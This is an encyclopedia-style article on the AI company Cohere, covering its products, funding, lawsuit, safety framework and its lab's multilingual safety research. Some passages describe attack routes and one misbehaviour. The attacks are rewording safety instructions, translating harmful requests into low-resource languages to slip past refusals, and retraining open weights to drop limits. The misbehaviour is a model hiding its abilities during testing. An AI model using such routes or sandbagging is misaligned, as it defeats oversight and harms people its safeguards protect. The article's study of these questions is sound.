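# Cohere and its research lab, Cohere Labs

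## What is Cohere, and who buys its models?

Cohere is an artificial intelligence company based in Toronto, Canada. Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded it in 2019. It builds large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but it has no mass-market chatbot of its own. Its customers are banks, telephone companies, manufacturers, defence contractors and governments, and many of them run Cohere's models on their own computers. The company also has a research lab, Cohere Labs, known for its work on languages other than English and on how researchers test AI models.

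### Language models and retrieval

A language model is a program that predicts text. To train one, a developer splits an enormous collection of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each round the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the predictions slightly better. The developer then trains the model on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better, which turns it into something like an assistant.

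"Weights" is another word for the parameters. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download those numbers and run the model, under a licence that may or may not allow commercial use. Developers that keep their weights private usually sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and get text back.

On its own, a model can draw only on what it learned in training. That doesn't include a particular bank's leave policy, and a model asked about it will often make up a plausible answer. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches first and then answers from the results. Patrick Lewis, who led the 2020 research that gave the method its name, later joined Cohere, and two of the company's product lines are built for the search step.

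Embed converts a passage of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The customer does this once for every document and stores the results. When an employee types a question, Embed converts that too, and a search program picks out the passages whose vectors point in most nearly the same direction. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the document's vector d:

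cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are largely unrelated. A search for "How long can I stay home with a newborn?" can therefore find a page on parental leave that shares almost no words with the question.

The comparison is fast because the document vectors already exist, but it is crude, since a single vector has to represent a whole passage. Rerank corrects for this by processing the question and one candidate passage together and giving the pair a relevance score. Scoring a million documents this way would take far too long, but scoring the hundred best candidates is quick. The system then sends the top few passages to Command, Cohere's family of text-generating models, which writes an answer that cites them. If the right passage isn't among them, the answer will be based on the wrong ones, however good the model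 is.

### The founders

In 2017, Gomez was a University of Toronto undergraduate and an intern at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, when he co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* with seven others. The paper introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use. Frosst worked at Google Brain's Toronto office with Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto professor whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. Zhang, who had also attended the university, knew Gomez from FOR.ai, an independent research group. Cohere adapted the group's name for Cohere For AI, the lab it launched in 2022 and now calls Cohere Labs.

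Hinton and fellow AI researchers Fei-Fei Li, Pieter Abbeel and Raquel Urtasun invested in Cohere's first large funding round in September 2021. (Hinton has since become the best-known scientist warning that AI could threaten humanity, a fear Gomez does not share.) Cohere opened its API to the public that year. In November 2021 it signed a multi-year deal with Google Cloud, which supplied the specialised chips, called TPUs, that Cohere used to train and run its models. A start-up with US$40 million in the bank could hardly have survived without access to another company's chips.

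### Why enterprises, and what private deployment changes

A free consumer chatbot costs its owner money every time someone uses it, and the companies that run the big ones have raised or earned more than Cohere ever had. Business customers pay from the first day. In its August 2025 funding announcement, Cohere also argued that "repurposed consumer models" were failing to serve the market for security-first business AI. Reuters' *AI startup Cohere valued at $6.8 billion in latest fundraising* (2025) similarly contrasted Cohere's enterprise-specific models with the broad models of OpenAI and Meta.

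OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell to enterprises, and Command is a general-purpose language model, so the contrast is slightly overstated. Cohere differs more clearly in where its models run. Under private deployment, the customer installs the weights on its own servers or in an isolated section of a cloud provider's. Prompts, documents and answers then stay within systems the customer controls, which matters a good deal to a bank with secrecy obligations or a shipyard with naval contracts. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, estimates that about 85% of Cohere's revenue comes from private deployments. This outside estimate deserves some caution, though it fits how Cohere markets itself.

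In a private deployment, the customer supplies and pays for the hardware. The customer also takes on more control. A company that serves its model over an API can watch for misuse, cut off an account or install a corrected model overnight. Cohere cannot see what happens inside a private deployment, so the customer has to do this work. That limits what any Cohere safety policy can do, including its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework of February 2025.

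### From Command to Command A+

The first Command models were available only as a service. Command R, released in March 2024, was the first whose weights Cohere made available. It had 35 billion parameters and ten main languages, including Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and Cohere had tuned it for retrieval and for operating other software. Command R+ followed in April 2024 with 104 billion parameters and the same ten languages. Command A, released in March 2025, was only slightly larger at 111 billion parameters, but it covered 23 languages and could take in about 256,000 tokens at once, twice as many as Command R+.

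Cohere's main selling point for Command A was that it could run on two data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The model has 111 billion parameters, which take up about 111 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. Two 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold that plus the text being processed. A customer who has to buy the hardware will care more about this than about a few points on a benchmark.

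All three of these releases carried a non-commercial licence, so researchers could download the weights and experiment, but businesses needed a contract with Cohere to use them. Command A+, released on May 20, 2026, came under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, alter and resell the model without paying. Two months later Cohere signed a letter from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, supporting open-weight models. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the notable absentee among the big AI companies. The change of licence gives up one source of income, since a company with capable engineers can now run Command A+ without paying Cohere. Cohere also loses the contract through which it could set terms for business users of its downloadable models.

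That leaves installation, support and the software built around the models, especially North. North is a workplace platform where employees search company documents, ask questions about them and set up agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other programs. It combines Command, Embed and Rerank, and customers can install it privately. The Royal Bank of Canada worked with Cohere on a version for banking in January 2025, and Bell Canada uses North internally. Cohere released a second version, North 2, in 2026.

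### Funding and revenue

Cohere's valuation roughly tripled between the autumn of 2025 and the autumn of 2026. When Cohere raised US$500 million in August 2025, Joelle Pineau joined as chief AI officer. Pineau, a professor at McGill University in Montreal, had led Meta's Fundamental AI Research group, one of the largest industrial AI research labs. A month later, two more investors added US$100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). One was the federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada.

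On October 29, 2026, Cohere (2026) announced the first close of its Series E round, which has a target of up to C$7 billion. Cohere gave its valuation as C$35.7 billion, while Bloomberg, as relayed by Dina (2026) in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, put it at US$20.5 billion before the new money. The two figures are roughly consistent, since adding the full round of about US$5 billion to Bloomberg's figure gives US$25.5 billion, which is close to C$35.7 billion at that week's exchange rate. Cohere's valuation therefore depends on raising the whole target. The company declined to say how much had already been committed, except that its finance chief said the first close included "most of it".

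Revenue figures come mostly from the press. The earliest in the table is from Datamation's *Canadian AI Startup Cohere Hits $7B Valuation*. Nearly all the figures are annualised, meaning a recent month's or quarter's recurring income is scaled up to a year.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2021 | US$40m (announced) | – | – |
| Feb 2022 | US$125m (announced) | – | – |
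| June 2023 | US$270m (announced) | US$2.2bn (reported) | US$13m, late 2023 |
| July 2024 | US$500m (reported) | US$5.5bn (reported) | US$22m, March 2024 |
| Aug 2025 | US$500m (announced) | US$6.8bn (announced) | US$100m, May 2025 |
| Sept 2025 | US$100m more (announced) | about US$7bn (reported) | US$150m, Oct 2025 |
| Oct 2026 | up to C$7bn (announced target) | C$35.7bn with the full round (announced); US$20.5bn without it (reported) | US$240m, Feb 2026 |

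In October 2026, Cohere said that its recurring revenue had grown by more than 165% in the year to the end of September, but it did not give a dollar figure. If recurring revenue started at about US$150 million, it reached roughly US$400 million, which would mean investors were paying around fifty times revenue. Cohere also said that its customer count had risen twentyfold in a year, to 300. That implies 15 customers in autumn 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the list of clients it was already advertising, so Cohere presumably defines "customer" narrowly.

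### Sovereign AI

Investors seem to be paying for a political idea called sovereign AI, which means AI that a country or organisation can run and govern without depending on a foreign supplier. Most of the leading models come from the United States or China, and a government that relies on an American company's API has to trust that neither the company nor US authorities will ever cut it off or demand its data. Running a model on the government's own hardware removes much of that worry, and Cohere was already selling private deployment.

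Canada has been Cohere's most generous government supporter. In December 2024 the federal government committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere buy computing power in a new Canadian data centre. CoreWeave operates the data centre with chips from Nvidia, a Cohere shareholder. Both companies are American, so the deal gave Canada only limited technological sovereignty. A later C$309 million computing deal with Bell AI Fabric, a division of Bell Canada, gave more of the work to a Canadian company. In June 2025 the Canadian and British governments each announced a partnership with Cohere to extend the use of AI in public services, though these were more statements of intent than purchases.

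The October 2026 investment is much larger. The government will buy up to C$1.6 billion in shares, in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is meeting its commitments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists those commitments: at least 1,000 new technical jobs and C$1.7 billion of additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, Canadian incorporation and headquarters, research partnerships, and continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The announcement gives no numerical target for the safety work. A week later Cohere gave a figure of more than C$4 billion for research and infrastructure in Canada, but that total covers 2024 to 2031 and so includes money it has already spent.

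Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, called the stake a big step toward digital sovereignty. The stake would be small, about 4.5% of the company if Ottawa invests the full sum at the announced valuation. Even so, the federal government is now Cohere's investor and partner while also writing Canada's AI rules, and those roles could conflict.

Abroad, Cohere has mostly worked through national partners. In Japan, it developed Takane, a Japanese-language model built on Command R+, with the technology company Fujitsu. Fujitsu sells Takane to organisations that want to keep their data in-house. Cohere made a similar arrangement with LG in South Korea.

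Defence is a growing part of the business. Palantir, the American data-analysis company that serves armies and intelligence agencies, has deployed Cohere's models for some of its customers, a relationship that became public in late 2024. The French defence group Thales became a partner in December 2025, for naval and maritime systems. The Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean signed a contract in January 2026 for ship design and procurement, and in March the Swedish company Saab announced that it would use Cohere's technology to support its GlobalEye surveillance aircraft. The German submarine maker TKMS is also a customer. Hanwha Ocean and TKMS were the two finalists to build Canada's new submarines, and Saab has been offering GlobalEye to the Canadian air force. A contract with Canada's favourite AI company may help their bids, so it is difficult to tell from outside how much of this demand is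 for the models themselves.

The largest step in the strategy is the merger with Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg language-model company that had set out to be a German rival to OpenAI. The two companies announced the plan in April 2026, along with US$600 million for Cohere from Schwarz Group, the retailer behind the Lidl supermarkets and a major Aleph Alpha shareholder. They signed a binding agreement on September 16. They did not publish a price; the US$20 billion in the title of *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) is a reported value for the two firms together. Cohere said the combined company would keep the Cohere name, employ more than 1,000 people and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, is to become chief operating officer when the deal closes.

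The September merger agreement still needed regulators' approval, and on October 29 Cohere was "in the final steps" of the purchase, according to *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026). No closing has been announced since. Some accounts wrongly treat the merger as complete since April.

A second European purchase is at an earlier stage. On October 15, 2026, Cohere announced a proposed agreement to acquire AISLE, a security start-up with Czech roots whose software finds and repairs previously unknown flaws in other software. Cohere plans to build a security business, Cohere Cyber, around it. Rieger wrote two weeks later that Cohere had bought the company, but Cohere's announcement described only a letter of intent.

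### The publishers' lawsuit

In February 2025, fourteen news publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Forbes, The Guardian and the Toronto Star, sued Cohere for copyright infringement in federal court in New York. They accuse Cohere of copying their articles without permission to train Command. They also say that when users asked about the news, Cohere's system fetched articles from the web, some from behind paywalls, and Command gave users the full text, large parts of it, or summaries so close that nobody would need to visit the original. Much of the publishers' evidence came from a panel in Cohere's own chat interface that displayed the retrieved texts.

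In their trademark claim, the publishers say that Command, with retrieval switched off, invented articles and attributed them to real newspapers. In one of their examples, when asked for a Guardian article on the Hamas attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, Command produced a text under The Guardian's name that mixed up the attack with a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia.

Cohere called the suit misguided and frivolous. In May 2025 it asked the court to dismiss part of the case. It argued that copyright protects a writer's expression but not the facts, so a summary of the news doesn't infringe. It also said that the publishers had contrived their prompts to get the output they wanted and hadn't shown any real customer doing the same. Finally, it argued that no reader would be confused about who had written Command's answers. It did not seek to dismiss the claims over training and word-for-word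 copying, so those would proceed whatever the court decided on the motion.

Judge Colleen McMahon refused the request in full in November 2025. McMahon concluded that some of the summaries followed the originals closely enough in structure and wording that a jury could find infringement, and that the publishers had plausibly argued that invented articles under their names could mislead readers. The ruling means only that the claims are strong enough to proceed. McMahon did not decide the biggest question in the case, whether training on copyrighted articles is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

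The publishers listed about 4,000 articles and asked for up to US$150,000 for each, a theoretical maximum of US$600 million, which is more than Cohere appears to earn in a year. The copyright claim covers both training and retrieval from the web. A defeat over training could affect every Command model Cohere has sold or given away, while a defeat over retrieval would do it relatively little harm, because most private customers search their own files.

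## How does Cohere judge AI risk, and how do outsiders judge Cohere?

Nearly all of Cohere's public promises about AI safety are voluntary. Its main safety document, the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, concentrates on harms that Cohere's customers already face, such as data breaches and biased hiring, because the company sells to organisations with their own security staff and compliance rules. The framework sets no limits for catastrophes that nobody has yet observed. Researchers who grade AI companies on their preparations for catastrophe have given Cohere low marks.

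### Voluntary commitments

In its early years Cohere set up an outside group, the Responsibility Council, to advise it on product and business decisions. In June 2022 it joined OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs in publishing best practices for companies that deploy language models. The three agreed to prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and consult the people their products affect.

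The White House commitments, which Cohere signed in September 2023, were more specific. Companies promised to test their models for dangers including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to protect unreleased weights, and to report what their models could and could not do. For the group that signed with Cohere, the promises covered only models more powerful than each company's own best at the time. Gomez told Axios (2023) that he was glad governments were thinking about regulation early, but that enterprise AI needed different rules from consumer products.

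Later that month Cohere signed Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI. The federal government meant the code as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The bill died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, but the code remained in place.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Cohere and fifteen other companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Cohere published its Framework on February 11, 2025, the last day of the Paris summit.

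In 2025 Cohere also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. This is the closest Cohere has come to a safety commitment with legal force, but the code's safety chapter applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

### Risk in the customer's setting

Under the Framework, Cohere first lists the harms a model could cause, through deliberate misuse or through bad output in ordinary use. It then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be in the setting where the customer will use the model.

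Cohere's risk ratings depend heavily on the setting in which a model is used. When a manager uses a model to summarise résumés, Cohere rates discrimination as highly likely, citing a large body of research, and as highly severe, because applicants could lose out on jobs. When someone asks a model for malware, Cohere rates the severity as high to very high but the likelihood as low, because enterprises usually control what employees may do with company systems. Cohere focuses on likely harms, so it gives biased hiring more attention than cybercrime. This seems about right for a bank, where an employee who asks for ransomware will probably get caught, but a résumé summary that plays down foreign degrees may go unnoticed for years.

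Cohere also treats excessive refusal as a possible harm. For example, if a model declines to summarise résumés more often when they aren't in English, it harms the applicants who wrote them.

Customers can adjust some of this with Safety Modes, settings that control how strictly a model limits its output. A newspaper might choose "contextual" so the model will discuss violent historical events. A large employer might choose "strict", which rules out profanity, explicit content and violence. According to Cohere's developer documentation, a Safety Mode adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and developers can switch it off.

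Cohere red-teams its models during development and after launch, deliberately trying to make them produce harmful output to find their weaknesses. It sometimes does this with outsiders such as the US standards agency NIST or the non-profit Humane Intelligence. In one exercise, testers reworded a model's safety instructions to see whether it would still follow them, and Cohere turned the results into a test for later models. It also runs public benchmarks such as BOLD, which measures bias in generated text. Before major releases, outside security testers try to break into the software containers Cohere uses to ship its models.

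Gomez delegates the final release decision to Cohere's Chief Scientist. It helps that one identifiable person is responsible. But the Chief Scientist is presumably also responsible for how well the models perform, and Cohere describes no separate risk officer or board committee that can overrule the decision.

Cohere (2025) promised to update the Framework when announcing it. On December 2, 2026, the announcement page still described the February 2025 document as the first published version. That version predates Command A+, North 2 and Pineau's arrival as chief AI officer.

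### The release rule

Cohere considers a model safe to launch when its tests show "no significant regressions" compared with models it has already launched, a rule it calls its "bright line". The rule is easy to apply, and it should stop Cohere from giving up safety for better performance. But it doesn't require any particular level of safety, and Cohere doesn't define "significant". This is an analysis of the text, and there is no public evidence that Cohere has released a less safe model because of these gaps.

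One gap is that small declines can add up. Let sₙ be the safety score of the nth model and ε the largest drop that Cohere would dismiss as insignificant. If Cohere compares each model only with the one before it, the rule requires:

sₙ ≥ sₙ₋₁ − ε

If each release can score up to ε below the last, the score could fall by as much as nε over n releases without breaking the rule. These drops need not be tiny. If a model refuses 95% of 500 harmful requests and its successor refuses 93%, the difference could easily be chance, but five such drops would lower the refusal rate to 85%. Cohere could prevent this by comparing each model with the best earlier one or with a fixed minimum. It may already do so, since it refers to earlier "model versions" in the plural.

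Old tests can also miss new abilities. A model that has become much better at breaking into computer networks hasn't regressed on anything, and the change will look like progress on a coding benchmark. Cohere can write new tests, as it did after the red-teaming exercise, but the rule doesn't require it to look for dangerous abilities that the previous model lacked.

Open weights are a more serious problem for the Framework. Cohere rates malware as unlikely because employers police their own systems, and it acknowledges that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have "a different risk profile". Anyone can download Command A+, including people with no employer watching. They can leave out the safety instruction or retrain the model to ignore its limits, and Cohere cannot recall the weights. The Framework has no separate procedure for open-weight releases. Command A+ may add little danger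 if stronger open models are already available. To argue this, Cohere would have to compare Command A+ with other companies' models, but the release rule compares it only with Cohere's own.

### Why Cohere sets no catastrophic thresholds

Several AI companies set capability thresholds in advance. If a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, for instance, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Cohere decided against this. It limits its release decisions to risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and argues that research on catastrophic risks is too immature to support thresholds. Studies of biological weapons, in its view, look at access to information and neglect the other steps an attacker would need to complete. Cohere also says that they do not systematically compare language models with other sources of information, such as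 the internet. (Sara Hooker, who then ran the company's research lab, had separately criticised thresholds based on the computing power used in training.)

Cohere is right that knowing how to make a pathogen is a long way from making one. But its second complaint, that nobody had properly compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, was too sweeping even in February 2025. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had each made that comparison in 2024. Neither found a statistically significant advantage from the model, which supported Cohere's relaxed view of the risk.

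In May 2025 Anthropic reported less reassuring evidence from a trial in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with its new model, Claude Opus 4, scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. The trial measured only plans, so Cohere's point about the rest of the chain still applies. But it was the kind of systematic comparison Cohere had asked for, and Cohere has not revised the Framework in response.

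The decision is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Cohere had signed. The Seoul commitments called for thresholds for severe risks, and a comparison with last year's model is a threshold only in a very loose sense. The White House commitments included biological and nuclear dangers as subjects for red teaming. Cohere could reply that its models are less capable than the leading ones and that its customers have little use for virology. That would be a reasonable argument for simple thresholds and cheap tests, but a weaker one for having none.

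### How outsiders score Cohere

SaferAI, a French non-profit, examined the twelve safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Cohere's framework received the lowest score.

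| Part of the assessment | Cohere | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 12% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Much of Cohere's result follows from its decision on thresholds. Many of the criteria concern how much risk a company will accept, which measurements would show that a model had become too dangerous, and what the company would do then. A company that rejects this approach will score close to zero on all of those criteria.

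Cohere did better where the criteria matched its method. It had the highest score of the twelve companies, 75%, for prioritising the most severe and probable risks, because it rates the likelihood and severity of different harms. It scored no more than 10% for explaining why it leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI, which seems a little harsh, since most companies explain less about the risks they exclude.

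Stelling and colleagues graded companies' published frameworks rather than their practice, so a careful company with a thin document would score worse than a careless one with an impressive document. They also set a standard that no AI company comes close to meeting. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Last place is also less damning because six companies that had made the same promise, including France's Mistral, had published no framework.

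Cohere did better on the White House commitments, though it still scored below average. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues at Stanford, Brown and Harvard looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept their promises. Cohere earned 13 of 30 points, or about 43%, against an average of 53%. Its score was typical of the eight companies that signed in September 2023, which averaged 45%.

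Four of Cohere's 13 points were for labelling AI-generated sound and images. Cohere got these points automatically because its models produced only text. It scored zero on protecting model weights, as did ten other companies. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, six weeks before Cohere published the Framework. The Framework describes strict limits on internal access to unreleased weights, which might have earned Cohere a point or two.

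The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, published by a Stanford-led team in October 2023, gave Cohere 34 points out of 100, slightly below the average of 37. Cohere does not appear in the 2024 or 2025 editions. From 2024 the index relied largely on reports that developers prepared, so Cohere may simply not have taken part, but outsiders can no longer use the index to tell whether it has become more open.

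In 2026 Cohere published a summary of the training data for Command A+, as the EU AI Act requires. The official template for these summaries covers broad types of data and the most heavily used web domains. A newspaper could learn from such a summary whether Cohere had used its website heavily, but not which articles Cohere had copied.

### What Cohere's leaders think

In June 2023, when many of his peers were signing statements about human extinction, Gomez called debating the subject an "absurd use of our time", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’*. He was more worried about convincing fake accounts flooding social media. A year later he was still sceptical of doomsday scenarios and expected that it would "take us a while to exceed human capabilities uniformly", according to The Canadian Press' *Cohere co-founder ‘skeptical’ of AI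 creating sci-fi doomsday scenarios* (2024).

Frosst went further at a Toronto research conference in early 2026, saying that language models would not destroy humanity or eliminate all jobs, which puts him at odds with Hinton, his former mentor. He said AI is very useful and will change the economy, but is "not a god inside a computer". BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric* describes him asking the audience who thought language models threatened humanity's existence. Only a few hands went up, and Frosst said there would have been many more in 2023. Pineau takes a similar view. In AFP's *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult* (2026), she listed the real risks as disruption to jobs, data privacy and the security of infrastructure. She gave the company's slogan as "ROI over AGI", meaning that Cohere would rather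 earn its customers a return on investment than pursue artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at all kinds of tasks.

By 2026 Gomez was giving more weight to security. After a lunch with G7 leaders in June, he said democracies should coordinate on child safety and cyber threats, according to French Tech Journal. He also described dependence on foreign AI as a danger in itself. In *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, Nolan (2026) reported Gomez's warning that a foreign government could cut off a country's access.

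The dispute with the larger labs escalated in September. On September 12, the four biggest endorsed slowing the development of their models (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to relax antitrust law so AI companies could work together on safety. The next day, in an essay on Cohere's website, Gomez called the proposal a cartel. He wrote that "AI needs guardrails"; the dispute was over who writes them. Two days later, he told an investment summit in Toronto that people should be wary whenever a chief executive wants antitrust law loosened in his own favour, according to La Presse Canadienne's *Les entreprises ne devraient pas s'autoréguler sur la sécurité en IA* (2026).

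His main historical example was the credit rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating firms official status without publishing how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The example is a good argument against letting a few companies control who may judge safety, but a poor one against strict standards, because the rating firms were too lenient.

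Gomez asked about the labs' motives, and AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) also raised the question of what they had to gain. Cohere has interests of its own. Rules written by its largest rivals could be expensive for it to follow, and it sells itself as the alternative to those rivals.

In September, Gomez warned that many people underestimate the scale and pace of the coming change, and that attacking computer systems is getting cheaper faster than defending them. These warnings would have sounded odd coming from him in 2023. He still dismisses extinction scenarios, and he challenged doomsday predictions at the ALL IN conference that same week, according to *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026). Given his concern about cyber attacks, it is hard to see why Cohere has no threshold for a model's ability to carry them out.

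People who take catastrophic risk seriously could accept everything Gomez says about cartels and still think Cohere's approach inadequate. Stelling and colleagues give the main reason. Aviation and other dangerous industries became safer by learning from accidents, but that doesn't work if the first accident is a pandemic or an AI system that people can no longer control. AI abilities can also improve faster than safeguards, and a sufficiently capable model might hide what it can do during testing. Under those conditions, a company that waits for an observable risk may not get a chance to correct its mistake. Thresholds let a company decide, before it is under pressure to launch, what evidence would be enough to make it stop.

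Cohere's best answer is probably that it builds smaller models for business, and that companies with more powerful models will encounter the dangers first. This argument has some merit, and it would justify lighter precautions than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. But Cohere would still need to decide which findings from those companies would make it change its approach, and it has not named any.

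## How has Cohere's research lab tried to make models safe in many languages?

A model that refuses a dangerous request in English will sometimes answer the same request in Swahili. This is the kind of already observable risk that Cohere thinks deserves attention, and it has been the main safety subject of the company's research lab. The lab has collected data from volunteers around the world, released models for up to 101 languages and tested several ways of making them safer. Its methods work fairly well in widely spoken languages, but there is much less evidence that they work in languages with little training text.

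### From Cohere For AI to Cohere Labs

FOR.ai, the lab's forerunner, was a loose community of volunteers who did machine-learning research outside universities and big companies. When Cohere launched the lab in 2022, it hired Sara Hooker from Google Brain to run it. Hooker grew up in Africa and had set up Google's research lab in Ghana. Cohere called the new lab a non-profit, though it relied on Cohere's backing and often published with the company's staff.

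The lab kept FOR.ai's open membership. Volunteers can join its Open Science Community, which did much of the work on the Aya datasets. The scholars programme, which began in 2023, paid people with few or no publications to do research with the lab's staff for several months. Catalyst Grants support outside projects that use Cohere's models. In a December 4, 2026 post, Cohere described a recent grant to Lemy, a non-profit tool in Toronto that helps frontline workers find housing, food and employment resources. The post also profiled Irem Ergun, who joined the community as a volunteer four years earlier and later became an employee. The page's menu lists the community and the grants but not the scholars programme, so Cohere may have closed the programme.

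Cohere renamed the lab Cohere Labs in 2025. Hooker left the same year and founded a start-up, Adaption Labs, with Sudip Roy, another former Cohere executive. Marzieh Fadaee, who had spent a decade researching machine translation, took over in September 2025, according to World Summit AI's *Multilingual AI's Longitude Problem*. Under Fadaee the lab still works mostly on languages, though its recent papers also cover coding agents and automation. In May 2026 Mila, a Montreal research institute, announced a planned collaboration with Cohere to test models across languages and cultures (Mila, 2026). It will start with Quebec French, which is commercially valuable to a company that sells to Canadian governments.

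### Why safety training in English doesn't carry over

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of them paired with refusals. Most of these examples are in English, and few are in Zulu. The model will refuse the same request in Zulu only if it processes it in roughly the same way as the English version, which is more likely if its training data contained plenty of Zulu.

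Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, looked for the point of failure inside three small models, including the lab's Aya Expanse 8B. Earlier research had found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If h is the list of activations for a request and r is the refusal direction, the model refuses, roughly, when:

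r · h > τ

where τ is a threshold. In languages with a moderate amount of data, such as Turkish and Hindi, a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by looking at the activations. Yet r · h often fell short of the threshold, and the model answered. In Yoruba and Zulu, which have much less data, even the classifier did little better than chance in the model's later layers. More refusal training might fix the first problem, but the second probably calls for a model that is better at the language.

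Cohere (2024) argued in a policy primer, *The AI Language Gap*, that models with weak safeguards in some languages endanger everyone. Speakers of those languages get less protection, and a malicious English speaker can translate a request into the language in which the model is least likely to refuse it. Cohere also warned that models trained on too few languages favour English-speaking and North American viewpoints.

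The gap between languages tends to grow, because developers now use models to write and grade training data. If current models handle a language badly, the training data for that language will be bad, and later models will handle it badly too. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), a longer paper from the lab, calls on policymakers to support multilingual datasets, research and more openness about what models can do in each language.

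Translating English safety data helps with requests that would be harmful anywhere, such as how to build a bomb, but it misses slurs and prejudices that exist in only one country.

### The Aya datasets and models

In 2023 the lab began the Aya project, in which volunteers used a website to write questions and answers in their own languages and to correct one another's work. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024) reported in *Aya Dataset* that the volunteers had written or edited about 204,000 pairs in 65 languages. They also built a larger collection of 513 million examples in 114 languages by rewriting existing datasets as instructions and translating others by machine. The volunteers' examples made up only about one in 2,500 of the total, but they were the least likely to read like translated English.

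The lab used this data to train Aya 101, which it released in February 2024. The lab started from mT5, a 13-billion-parameter Google model that already covered 101 languages, and trained it to follow instructions. *Aya Model* (2024) credits more than 3,000 collaborators from 110 countries. Aya 101 covered more than twice as many languages as other open-source models, according to Axios' *New AI polyglot launched to help fill massive language gap in field* (2024).

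To make Aya 101 safer, the lab gave a stronger model a safety instruction and had it write refusals to harmful requests. It then trained Aya on those refusals with the instruction removed, so that Aya would refuse without it. Human experts judged that this cut harmful answers to hostile prompts by 78–89%. However, Aya could learn only the kinds of refusals that the stronger model could write.

Aya 101 covered 101 languages but was not very good in any one of them, partly because they all had to share the same parameters. Aya 23, released in May 2024 with 8 billion or 35 billion parameters, covered only 23 languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), an outside paper that uses Aya 23, describes this as choosing depth over breadth. Aya Expanse kept the same 23 languages in October 2024 but used better synthetic data and more preference training. Aya Vision added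 images in March 2025. About half the world's people speak at least one of the 23 languages, but none of the languages is from sub-Saharan Africa.

Tiny Aya, the first big Aya release under Fadaee, restored some of the earlier language coverage in February 2026. It covers about 70 languages with only 3.35 billion parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary device without an internet connection. Cohere Labs' *Unlocking AI's potential, one language at a time* presents this as the main attraction. One version is meant to perform evenly across all the languages, and three others specialise in groups of regions. The lab later added two versions that write out their reasoning before answering, one in English and the other in the language of the question.

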